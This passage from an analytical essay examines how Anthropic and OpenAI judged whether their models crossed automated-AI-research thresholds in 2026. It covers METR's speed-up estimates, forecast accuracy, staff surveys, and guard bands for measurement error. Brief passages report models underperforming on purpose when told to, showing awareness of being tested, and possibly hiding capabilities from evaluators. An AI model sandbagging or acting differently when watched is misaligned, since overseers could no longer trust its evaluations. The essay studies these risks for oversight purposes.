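| The same model, also requiring a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of the data come from a single company. The update also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for that cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If the share were 50%, METR's estimate of 1.9 would imply a speed-up from AI of 1.45 instead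 of about 1.7. A forecast that started from 1.45 would probably give later dates.

The forecast is also sensitive to the speed-up chosen as the threshold. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast coding automation by subtracting 1 from the speed-up due to AI and extrapolating the growth of the remainder. For example, staff in Anthropic's informal polls reported a speed-up of about 4 in April and 12 in October, so the remainder rose from 3 to 11, doubling about every 3.2 months. At that rate, a hundredfold speed-up would come about 10 months after October and a thousandfold speed-up about 21 months after October.

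Staff probably exaggerate, but correcting for this changes the forecast little. Shrinking both figures in the proportion that Greenblatt applied to the first gives 1.55 and about 4.7. The starting point is lower but the growth is faster, so the hundredfold date moves by less than a month. Choosing a thousandfold target instead of a hundredfold one moves the date by almost a year, and nobody knows which target corresponds to full automation.

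### How good were earlier forecasts?

Most outside forecasters expected less acceleration in 2026 than METR found. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times. In August, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

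Forecasts of test scores have also been too low. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In a later survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

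Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

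Some progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts estimated that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Naam calculates that the task horizons implied by *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see on their own research tasks.

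These misses are weaker evidence than they look. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were only 1.3 times, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. The forecasters also read each other's work and relied on much of the same public data, so their misses were not independent. Some of the tests were also small. A reader of FRI's survey pointed out that the hard programming set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving five.

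An evaluator also can't fix the problem by assuming that progress will always beat the forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, its final takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Anyone who used that correction would have been caught off guard nine months later, when the group judged AI's effect on research to be ahead of the scenario.

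A sensible warning sign can still miss acceleration. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote that a key thing to watch was whether Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would mean six months of progress in two months. It reached 3.1 hours. A company that had used this as its test for acceleration would have passed, although METR later estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled over a period that included that model.

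A threshold based on the typical outside forecast would probably not have given early warning in 2026. Better access might have helped more than better forecasting. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks before METR's report.

### Is "expected" good enough?

The case for acting on a forecast is strongest when the response takes a long time to prepare. Suppose a company needs nine months to secure its models against theft by a foreign government. If it starts only after confirming that the pace of progress has doubled, it will make as much progress before the security is ready as it used to make in 18 months.

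A forecast can also settle cases that measurement cannot. METR's estimate of 1.9 was too close to 2 to show clearly which side of the line Anthropic was on. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If that is right, waiting for a more precise measurement of the past year would delay the decision without changing it.

The most serious objection is that the company usually makes the forecast itself. Brinsa says Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. When estimates are this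 close to the line, the result depends on whoever chooses the wording, and that person may have reasons to lean either way. A company might want to avoid restrictions, or to convince investors that its models are improving faster than anyone else's.

A forecast without a date is also almost impossible to refute. If a company expects a doubling and none has come after a year, it can still say that one is on the way. A company that slows down in response to a forecast may prevent the acceleration and make a good forecast look bad. The AI Futures Project deals with this by forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

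Staff and regulators may also start to ignore early alarms after a few false ones. Suppose that responding too late would do four times as much damage as responding needlessly. The company should then act whenever the forecast probability is above 20%, the point at which acting and waiting have the same expected damage. But even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, four out of five alarms raised at 20% will be false.

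### Giving the forecast a probability and a date

A better rule would specify how likely the doubling has to be, by when, and who decides. It might require action if outside forecasters give at least a 20% chance that the company's models will improve at twice the baseline rate over the next nine months. The rule would also have to specify the panel in advance, because the choice of forecasters can determine whether the rule is triggered. In METR's pilot, the experts' median forecast would have met a 15% threshold, but the superforecasters' median would not have.

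Outside forecasters need inside data to be worth consulting. METR offers a partial model, since it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. A probability is also a high-level conclusion, so a forecaster could publish one under similar terms. Readers would have to take the reasoning on trust, but they could check later whether events the forecaster gave a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

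Wording the forecast question is harder than choosing the probability that would trigger the line. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027, but Google could resolve that question either way by deciding what to report. FutureSearch also gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", after OpenAI had announced that it had. The doubt was about whether the system counted as autonomous.

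FRI handled a similar problem by specifying who decides. Its question about human-level AI resolves as "yes" when more than half of its panel agrees that such AI exists. For a pace threshold, an independent evaluator could decide by scoring successive models on an agreed set of benchmarks and announcing the result on a fixed day. If the company had deliberately slowed its research in the meantime, the question would be void and would not count against the forecasters.

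Davidson proposed several measures that would fit such a rule. Companies would measure their software progress every two months, and an outside body would have to approve any decision to speed up capabilities rapidly. Companies would also forecast how fast they *could* progress, for instance if they put all their resources into capabilities or trained a model with ten times the compute. This forecast is useful because a company may choose to move slowly even though its models would let it, or a thief who stole them, move much faster.

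Short deadlines would let forecasters build a track record within a year or two. Epoch AI describes an annual AI Digest survey in which about half the questions concern benchmarks related to AI research, and those questions can all be scored soon afterwards. Skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting the pace of research, so the panel should also answer questions about pace. If a company acted on a forecast of doubling within nine months and the evaluator then found none, the trigger would lapse unless the panel renewed it with a new date.

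## How have developers judged real models close to the line?

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model was below its threshold for automated AI research, and in November it declared the threshold met. A week later OpenAI first rated a publicly released model High for self-improvement. Each company chose the evidence, weighed it and announced the verdict itself.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen people

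Anthropic's lower threshold at the start of the year was AI that could fully automate entry-level research work at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show whether it had crossed that threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

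Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and reported that none of the 16 participants believed it had. Five of them first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, which METR considered a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the result. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

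Anthropic used the same survey to support the "very low" rating for automated research in its February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey was too weak to support that rating. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought it was 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

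METR treated the small sample and the leading wording as lesser faults. A label in the survey's key table described capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could have nudged staff towards low answers. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even a friendly follow-up skews a survey if only those people receive it, because anyone who chose the reassuring answer by mistake gets no chance to correct it.

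Even a larger and more neutral survey about replacing people would have missed a dramatic speed-up in research if each job kept some part that only people could do. METR argued that AI could cause such a speed-up without fully automating research, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. If people kept only a tenth of the work, AI could make researchers nearly ten times as productive. On the simplest assumptions, making them nine times as productive is enough to double the overall pace of progress.

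By November this had become METR's main objection. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping people do research, and nobody thought AI had replaced the company's researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's report did not include enough evidence to establish this, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

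The review was also slow. METR received the non-public material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published in May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. According to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on that model's system card, Anthropic again found the risk low, but had to make judgement calls because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

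Anthropic had partly prepared for a wrong verdict. Once a model crossed the threshold, its policy required a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 met that standard even though the company had judged the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold is a good way to handle a doubtful case when the required response is a document, but it is harder when the response is a halt to training or a year of security work.

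### Just under two

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July, including an internal system the company called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research but was not broadly slowing its development.

The rewritten policy now required Anthropic to consider both whether AI could replace its researchers and whether the pace of progress had doubled. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes CoBench, a new test for the first question. Anthropic takes problems that its staff have already solved and checks how many a model can trace to their root cause. It thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored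 62.8%.

Model 2 was therefore well short of the mark, though the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the scores are not shares of all the problems its researchers meet. If the filter removed 40% of the problems (an invented figure) and Model 2 could solve all of the removed ones, it would have solved about 78% of the full set, and the 85% mark would correspond to 91%.

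On Anthropic's capabilities index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills. Such a model could speed up research a good deal while scoring only slightly higher on an index meant to track overall progress.

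CoBench also leaves out much of a researcher's job, because somebody had already noticed each problem, decided it was worth solving and found the cause. An AI system could score 85% and still choose bad projects, so that score is a useful warning but a poor test of whether AI could replace the whole staff.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although its private estimate was just under 2. Brinsa reports both, along with a figure of 1.97 that METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report. That figure is separate from Anthropic's overall estimate and from METR's own later measurement of about 1.9.

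METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is a fair criticism. If the estimate was 1.97, the public statement was true, but nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than the company believed.

Anthropic had reasons to suspect that its estimate was too high. The Opus models were still on the old trend line of its capabilities index. Mythos was several months ahead of that line, but Anthropic did not think AI's help with research had caused the jump.

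Even so, the August verdict is the hardest of Anthropic's three to defend. Since 8 July, the policy had covered a doubling that Anthropic either observed or expected. If Anthropic thought it was close to a doubling and that AI's help was growing, it had good reason to expect one soon. It could consistently deny this only if it thought the true figure was well below 2 or that the growth would stall.

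METR found in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, even though their catastrophic risk was low. This makes sense because Anthropic described the threshold as "a potential early warning", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The danger Anthropic has in mind is much more extreme, with effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. At the 9-fold annual growth in Anthropic's worked example, that would be between 3 and 10.5 years of ordinary progress in one year, compared with two years of progress if the pace doubled.

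An early warning should be easy to trigger. If the danger lies far beyond a doubling, treating a 1.97-fold speedup as a doubling means starting to prepare a little early, which does much less harm than starting late. METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covered. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

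### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed over the following weeks:

| 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| August | AI speeds up research significantly, but not yet twofold |
| Late September | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold |

The last two statements came from the company's S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the amended version, Anthropic based its finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

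Cotra had gone further four days earlier, concluding from METR's assessment that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable, but it leaves out the requirement that the pace be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. METR's central figures fall short of that, though they are uncertain enough that the true pace could be above or below the threshold. The public evidence supports "probably at or near the threshold" better than "already past it". Anthropic avoids the problem by relying on expected progress, because a company that is near the threshold and speeding up can expect to cross it even if it cannot show that it has.

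This disagreement affects how to judge Anthropic's earlier conduct. If Cotra is right, the company used models in its own research for some time, perhaps months, after they had helped it cross the line. On Anthropic's account, it gave the warning before crossing the line, as an early-warning threshold requires. The redacted evidence might show who is right, but Cotra had not seen it.

Anthropic's November finding also differed from its February finding on Opus 4.6 because it concerned how fast a company was progressing, not whether one model could do a job. Anthropic said the November finding did not rest on current models. No particular model had failed a test, so a rule that restricted only "the model that crossed the line" would not have restricted any model.

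Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share filing, so Anthropic had a legal reason not to understate or exaggerate its position. It didn't have the same reason when it wrote its risk reports, so the filing is better evidence of what the company believed, although it adds no new measurement of the pace.

It's unclear whether METR's work changed Anthropic's mind. METR published on 5 November, between the two versions of the filing, but Anthropic had read the text beforehand to redact it. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research by an amount that was hard to determine.

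### OpenAI separates two sibling models

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect on researchers is equivalent to giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But OpenAI judges this mostly by testing what the model can do alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, rated none of that family's three models High. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results for a stronger model on five tests:

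| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Diagnose 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that took researchers hours or days to solve |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target score in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open model within five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems of the kind found in machine-learning competitions |

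OpenAI had introduced these tests with GPT-5.6 because models were saturating one of the older ones, and another included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI pays particular attention to debugging because a bug can waste computing power and hold up a research idea for days. It expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at other parts of research, since finding a bug often takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure.

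GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which matches 32 bugs out of 41. That was below OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High, so the pass mark must have been at least 33 bugs. Each bug was worth 2.4 percentage points. The word "indicative" suggests that OpenAI did not intend the mark to decide the rating alone, which is sensible with so few bugs.

OpenAI acknowledges that the other tests have limits. In NanoGPT, for instance, the model gets one chip and a small training setup. A good score shows that it can tune training code, but not that it could design and run the training of a frontier model, where one mistake can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips.

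On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model meeting the threshold that it was "deploying externally", so none of the GPT-6 models it had released earlier, including the first Astra, could have met it. Both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, so of the three categories, their ratings differed only in self-improvement.

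OpenAI's system card for the pair lists the tests used to assess the High level in a separate section from tests included for information. This helps readers, because a company with many tests could otherwise emphasise whichever ones suited its verdict. It would help more if OpenAI published the list and the pass marks before testing the model.

The statement covers only models OpenAI is "deploying externally," so an unreleased model could have reached High earlier without contradicting it. This gap is important because OpenAI uses models internally before it releases them, and a model does not have to be public to speed up the company's research.

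The standard of a mid-career engineer is also hard to apply to an AI agent. In October, agents working without help at OpenAI finished about 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A human engineer who failed at half of these tasks would not seem very capable. But a researcher can start ten agents at once and discard the failures, as long as checking the results does not take too long. Whether that is as useful as one reliable colleague depends on the work, and none of the five tests measures it. OpenAI could compare research teams with and without the model, though it has become difficult to take AI away from researchers.

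Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for rating Astra High "rather than dodging". He noted that the company had increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he did not expect these to be enough if they were ever really needed.

A High rating is in one way easier to trust than a lower one. A model may be able to hide its ability to find difficult bugs, but it cannot find one without that ability unless it cheats, so low scores need more checking than high ones. OpenAI found that the first GPT-6 Astra, when told to do badly on tests, could do so without being caught, though this is no evidence that Sol held back. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

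### Judging one's own models

Anthropic and OpenAI both found that older tests were too easy, and both now use real problems from their own research. A model is unlikely to have seen the answers to these problems on the internet. But outsiders can't rerun the tests, judge whether the problems are typical, or check whether the pass mark makes sense.

OpenAI used outside testers for other dangers. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking and reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But all five self-improvement tests in the same system card were OpenAI's own. The May critique that called for independent bodies to make these determinations had found the same pattern in the GPT-5.5 system card.

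Google's position is similar, since it uses its own record of faster research as evidence. FutureSearch was still forecasting whether Google DeepMind would report a crossing, which implies that Google DeepMind had not yet reported one. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission, which is a separate question from how much they speed up research.

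Mowshowitz takes the companies' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change or get round a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model below it is obviously dangerous. He thinks companies should be much slower to loosen a rule when a model is about to break it, and should accept some real drawbacks from keeping rules that turn out to be badly written.

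The companies' decisions in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic narrowed its pace test in July, when the pace was already close to the threshold. But four months later it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although the measured pace was still just below 2 and it could have waited. OpenAI also gave Astra a rating that brought extra scrutiny. Neither company simply avoided unwelcome verdicts, though a company has less reason to avoid a verdict if the consequences are small.

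A developer can misjudge the risk from its own models without being dishonest. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and Mowshowitz reports that it also revised its February rating to "low" in hindsight. Anthropic may have set the original February rating in good faith, but for six months it told the public that the risk was lower than it later believed.

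### The reply that no outsider has the data

The practical defence of self-assessment is that only the company has the records needed to judge its pace. Public test scores don't cover unreleased models, and outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips or how its researchers spend their time. An outside body without that information might judge less accurately than a biased insider.

METR's access to Anthropic grew enough during 2026 to weaken this defence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's research abilities mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, and ran a few tests of its own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. The study of research speed went much deeper:

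| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February risk report (published May) | Extra documents and answers to questions | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment risk (October) | The internal August risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
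| Research speed (November) | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the May and October reviews, and METR reported that the company's comments had not changed its October conclusions. But a veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because reviewers know that a harsh conclusion might never be published. By November, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something.

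Deeper access let METR find things that earlier reviewers could not have. METR could compare the public August report with the private one, which is how readers learned that "not yet by a factor of 2" concealed an estimate just below 2. It could also include unreleased models in the trend, and Mowshowitz lists internal forecasts and training compute records among the other material it saw. A small team did this in eleven weeks, so the lack of outside data looks more like a choice than a necessity.

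Anthropic still makes the final judgement, even with outside access. METR judged a threshold crossing plausible, but Anthropic decided when to announce one. Anthropic's April policy update also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body it set up, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in August that the trust had not requested a review of the new report, and thought it should next time.

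The access also depended on Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests and was not legally required to let METR in. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not need the company's consent, but Congress would then have to protect the details that Anthropic redacted because they could help its competitors go faster.

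## How should a pass/fail rule allow for measurement error?

An evaluator can pass a model or company that has crossed the threshold (a *false pass*) or fail one that hasn't (a *false fail*). Unless the measurement improves, a rule can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

For an accelerating capability, a false pass will usually do more damage than a false fail. The company continues without the safeguards it promised, and if the pace of progress has doubled, each month until the next test brings two months of progress at the old rate. The error also affects forecasts for weapons, hacking and loss of control, which all depend on the same pace. A false fail wastes money and may delay useful work, including work on defences, but a better measurement can reverse it. The harm it does depends on the required response, so more false fails are acceptable when a threshold calls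 for a report than when it calls for a halt.

### Nickel, steroids and speeding tickets

Laboratories have long had to decide whether a measurement close to a limit counts as a pass. The standard guidance is JCGM 106. OIML, the international body for legal metrology (measurement that the law relies on), republished it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

The simplest rule in the guidance is *simple acceptance*, under which an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. When the measured value is almost exactly at the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 50%. The rule is also called "shared risk" because the supplier and the customer agree to share the consequences of wrong verdicts. They usually also agree on how precise the measurement must be. For example, when inspectors check a measuring instrument, their own margin of error can be at most a third of the largest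 error they allow the instrument.

The alternative is a *guard band*, a margin between the stated limit and the reading at which one acts, sized to the measurement error. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* gives the example of steel that must contain 16% to 18% nickel. A laboratory measures 16.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The batch passes under simple acceptance. But if the customer wants to be 95% sure that an accepted batch meets the specification, the guard band is 1.64 standard errors wide, so the lowest acceptable reading is about 16.2% and the batch fails.

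A guard band can also protect whoever is being measured. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard error of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. OIML recommends this kind of margin when someone wants clear evidence of a violation before acting.

OIML calls the risk of a false pass the consumer's risk and the risk of a false fail the producer's risk. An AI company is the producer, but it also takes the measurement and writes the rule. The public bears much of the risk of a false pass and has not agreed to it.

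### Is 1.9 over a limit of 2?

METR's main estimate of Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. We can compare the results that different rules would give for this estimate if we assume a limit of twice METR's baseline and ignore the other conditions in Anthropic's policy.

The estimate is a ratio, so it makes sense to treat its error as log-normal, meaning that the error in its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, or from 0.41 to 1.03 in natural logs. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error in logs is 0.62 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.16. In logs, 1.9 is 0.05 below 2, which is about a third of a standard error, so there is a 37% chance that the true value is above 2.

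However, 1.9 is below the interval's logarithmic midpoint, which is the square root of 1.5 × 2.8, or 2.05. An error curve centred on 2.05 puts the chance that the true value is above the limit at 56%. The same published figures can therefore support the conclusion that the true value is probably below the limit or that it is probably above it.

The table shows the central estimate at which each rule counts the threshold as crossed, and how bad a false pass would have to be relative to a false fail to justify that rule.

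| Chance of a crossing at which the rule acts | Cost of a false pass ÷ cost of a false fail | Central estimate that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.54 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.75 |
| 50% (simple acceptance) | 1 | 2.00 |
| 80% | ¼ | 2.29 |
| 95% | 1/19 | 2.60 |

A rule that allows only a 5% chance of a false pass declares a crossing at 1.54, while one that requires 95% confidence in a crossing doesn't declare it until 2.60. If the pace doubled every year, going from 1.54 to 2.60 would take about nine months, during which the company would make roughly a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

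People can reach a verdict without agreeing on an exact tolerance. At a 37% chance that the threshold has been crossed, acting is the better choice if a false pass would be more than 1.7 times as bad as a false fail. Someone who thinks the two errors are about equally bad should wait for more evidence, but anyone who thinks a false pass is twice as bad should act on METR's figure.

The limit and the burden of proof are separate choices, and companies' frameworks usually set only the limit. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine when a threshold has been crossed as an open question. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be of a doubling. Its February staff survey amounted to simple acceptance, because the most reassuring answer meant a chance below 50%.

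In a more recent example, Anthropic said in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The next day the company declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. But "uncertain" could mean a 10% chance or a 45% chance that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, and a rule that acts at 20% would clear the model only in the first case.

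### Errors that the interval leaves out

A guard band is reliable only if it is based on a good estimate of the measurement error. OIML's procedures assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every known systematic error. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), the same guidance published under another title, adds that the quantity must be defined well enough to have "an essentially unique true value". The nickel content of a batch of steel has such a value, but the pace of AI progress at a company has one only after someone has chosen a baseline, a set of models and a scale.

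These choices can matter more than the interval does. The table keeps the same standard error and changes only the central estimate:

| Choice | Central estimate | Chance that the true value is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 37% |
| Leaving out the latest internal models | 1.7 | 15% |
| Using a baseline pace 20% faster | 1.6 | 7% |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 | 1% |

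The 20% is an invented figure for how slow Anthropic's baseline period might have been. The other estimates come from METR's study and from Mowshowitz. A company that tolerated a 5% chance of a false pass would declare a crossing in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Whoever chooses the models therefore has a lot of control over the verdict, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Measured time horizons also depend on the curve-fitting and the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found in March that a mistake in its curve-fitting had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. Older models' horizons changed less, so the mistake had also made progress look faster than it was. Restricting the test to private tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours on the full set to just over 7. If the limit had been eight hours, whether the model exceeded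 it would have depended on which set of tasks was used.

In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and removing them made the curve drop more steeply. A small improvement on easy tasks could therefore move a model from above a limit to below it.

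METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally kept the horizons within their published intervals, which are very wide. The interval for Anthropic's pace doesn't cover such changes as well, because other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates as low as 1.1, well below it.

Some hidden errors mostly make a false pass more likely. One is weak *elicitation*, where testers fail to get a model's best performance, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too little time. Another occurs when a model does badly on purpose, or behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' hidden capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of being tested more common, than the company believes. Running the same tests more times would narrow the interval around the score, but the score would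 still be too low.

The effect of low scores on the measured pace of progress depends on which models are underrated. If every model scores 3 points too low, the slope of the trend doesn't change. But suppose scores used to rise 10 points a year and rose 20 in the past year, and the newest model underperforms by 3 points. The measured rise is 17, so a doubling of the pace looks like a 1.7-fold increase. If testers instead underrated a model at the point where the trend bends, they would overestimate the acceleration, because the earlier slope would look too shallow and the later one too steep.

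*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden error in trials with people. Developers who dislike working without AI stay away, so recruiting more volunteers would not fix the error.

The best protection against measurement error is to settle as many choices as possible beforehand, including the baseline dates, the models, the version of the index, and how much effort testers must put into getting good results. The guard band, the margin around the limit, should cover the remaining error. Treating METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 as a 95% interval for a separate source of error raises the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.29 in logs. With a limit of 2, an evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of a false pass would declare a crossing at an estimate of 1.23, while one who needs 95% confidence that the limit has been crossed would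 wait until 3.24. With a margin that wide, the evaluator can say very little about whether the limit has been crossed.

### Five indicators, but not five witnesses

A company near its threshold will usually have several signs of acceleration, such as a capabilities index, task horizons, code counts, staff polls and the share of research that AI leads. Even if they all point the same way, they may not be independent evidence.

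These measures are not independent when the same few models drive all of them. An unusually good model raises the index and the horizon, and staff like it more and write more code with it. If developers have tuned a model to tasks that a program can grade, both the index and the horizon will overstate how useful it is for messier research. A model that hides its ability lowers both. Anthropic's index of AI-led research also depends on Claude for its grading. The August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review may catch mistakes, but it shouldn't count as an independent opinion on Claude.

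Suppose three indicators each measure the pace with a standard error of 0.16 in logs (the numbers here are invented). If their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the standard error to 0.09. Under a rule with a 5% tolerance, the trigger, meaning the measured pace that counts as a crossing, then rises from 1.54 for a single indicator to 1.72. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging cuts the standard error only to 0.14, and the trigger should be 1.58. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would therefore pass a company measured at 1.65 that should have failed. Even averaging a thousand indicators with the same correlation would raise the trigger only to 1.61.

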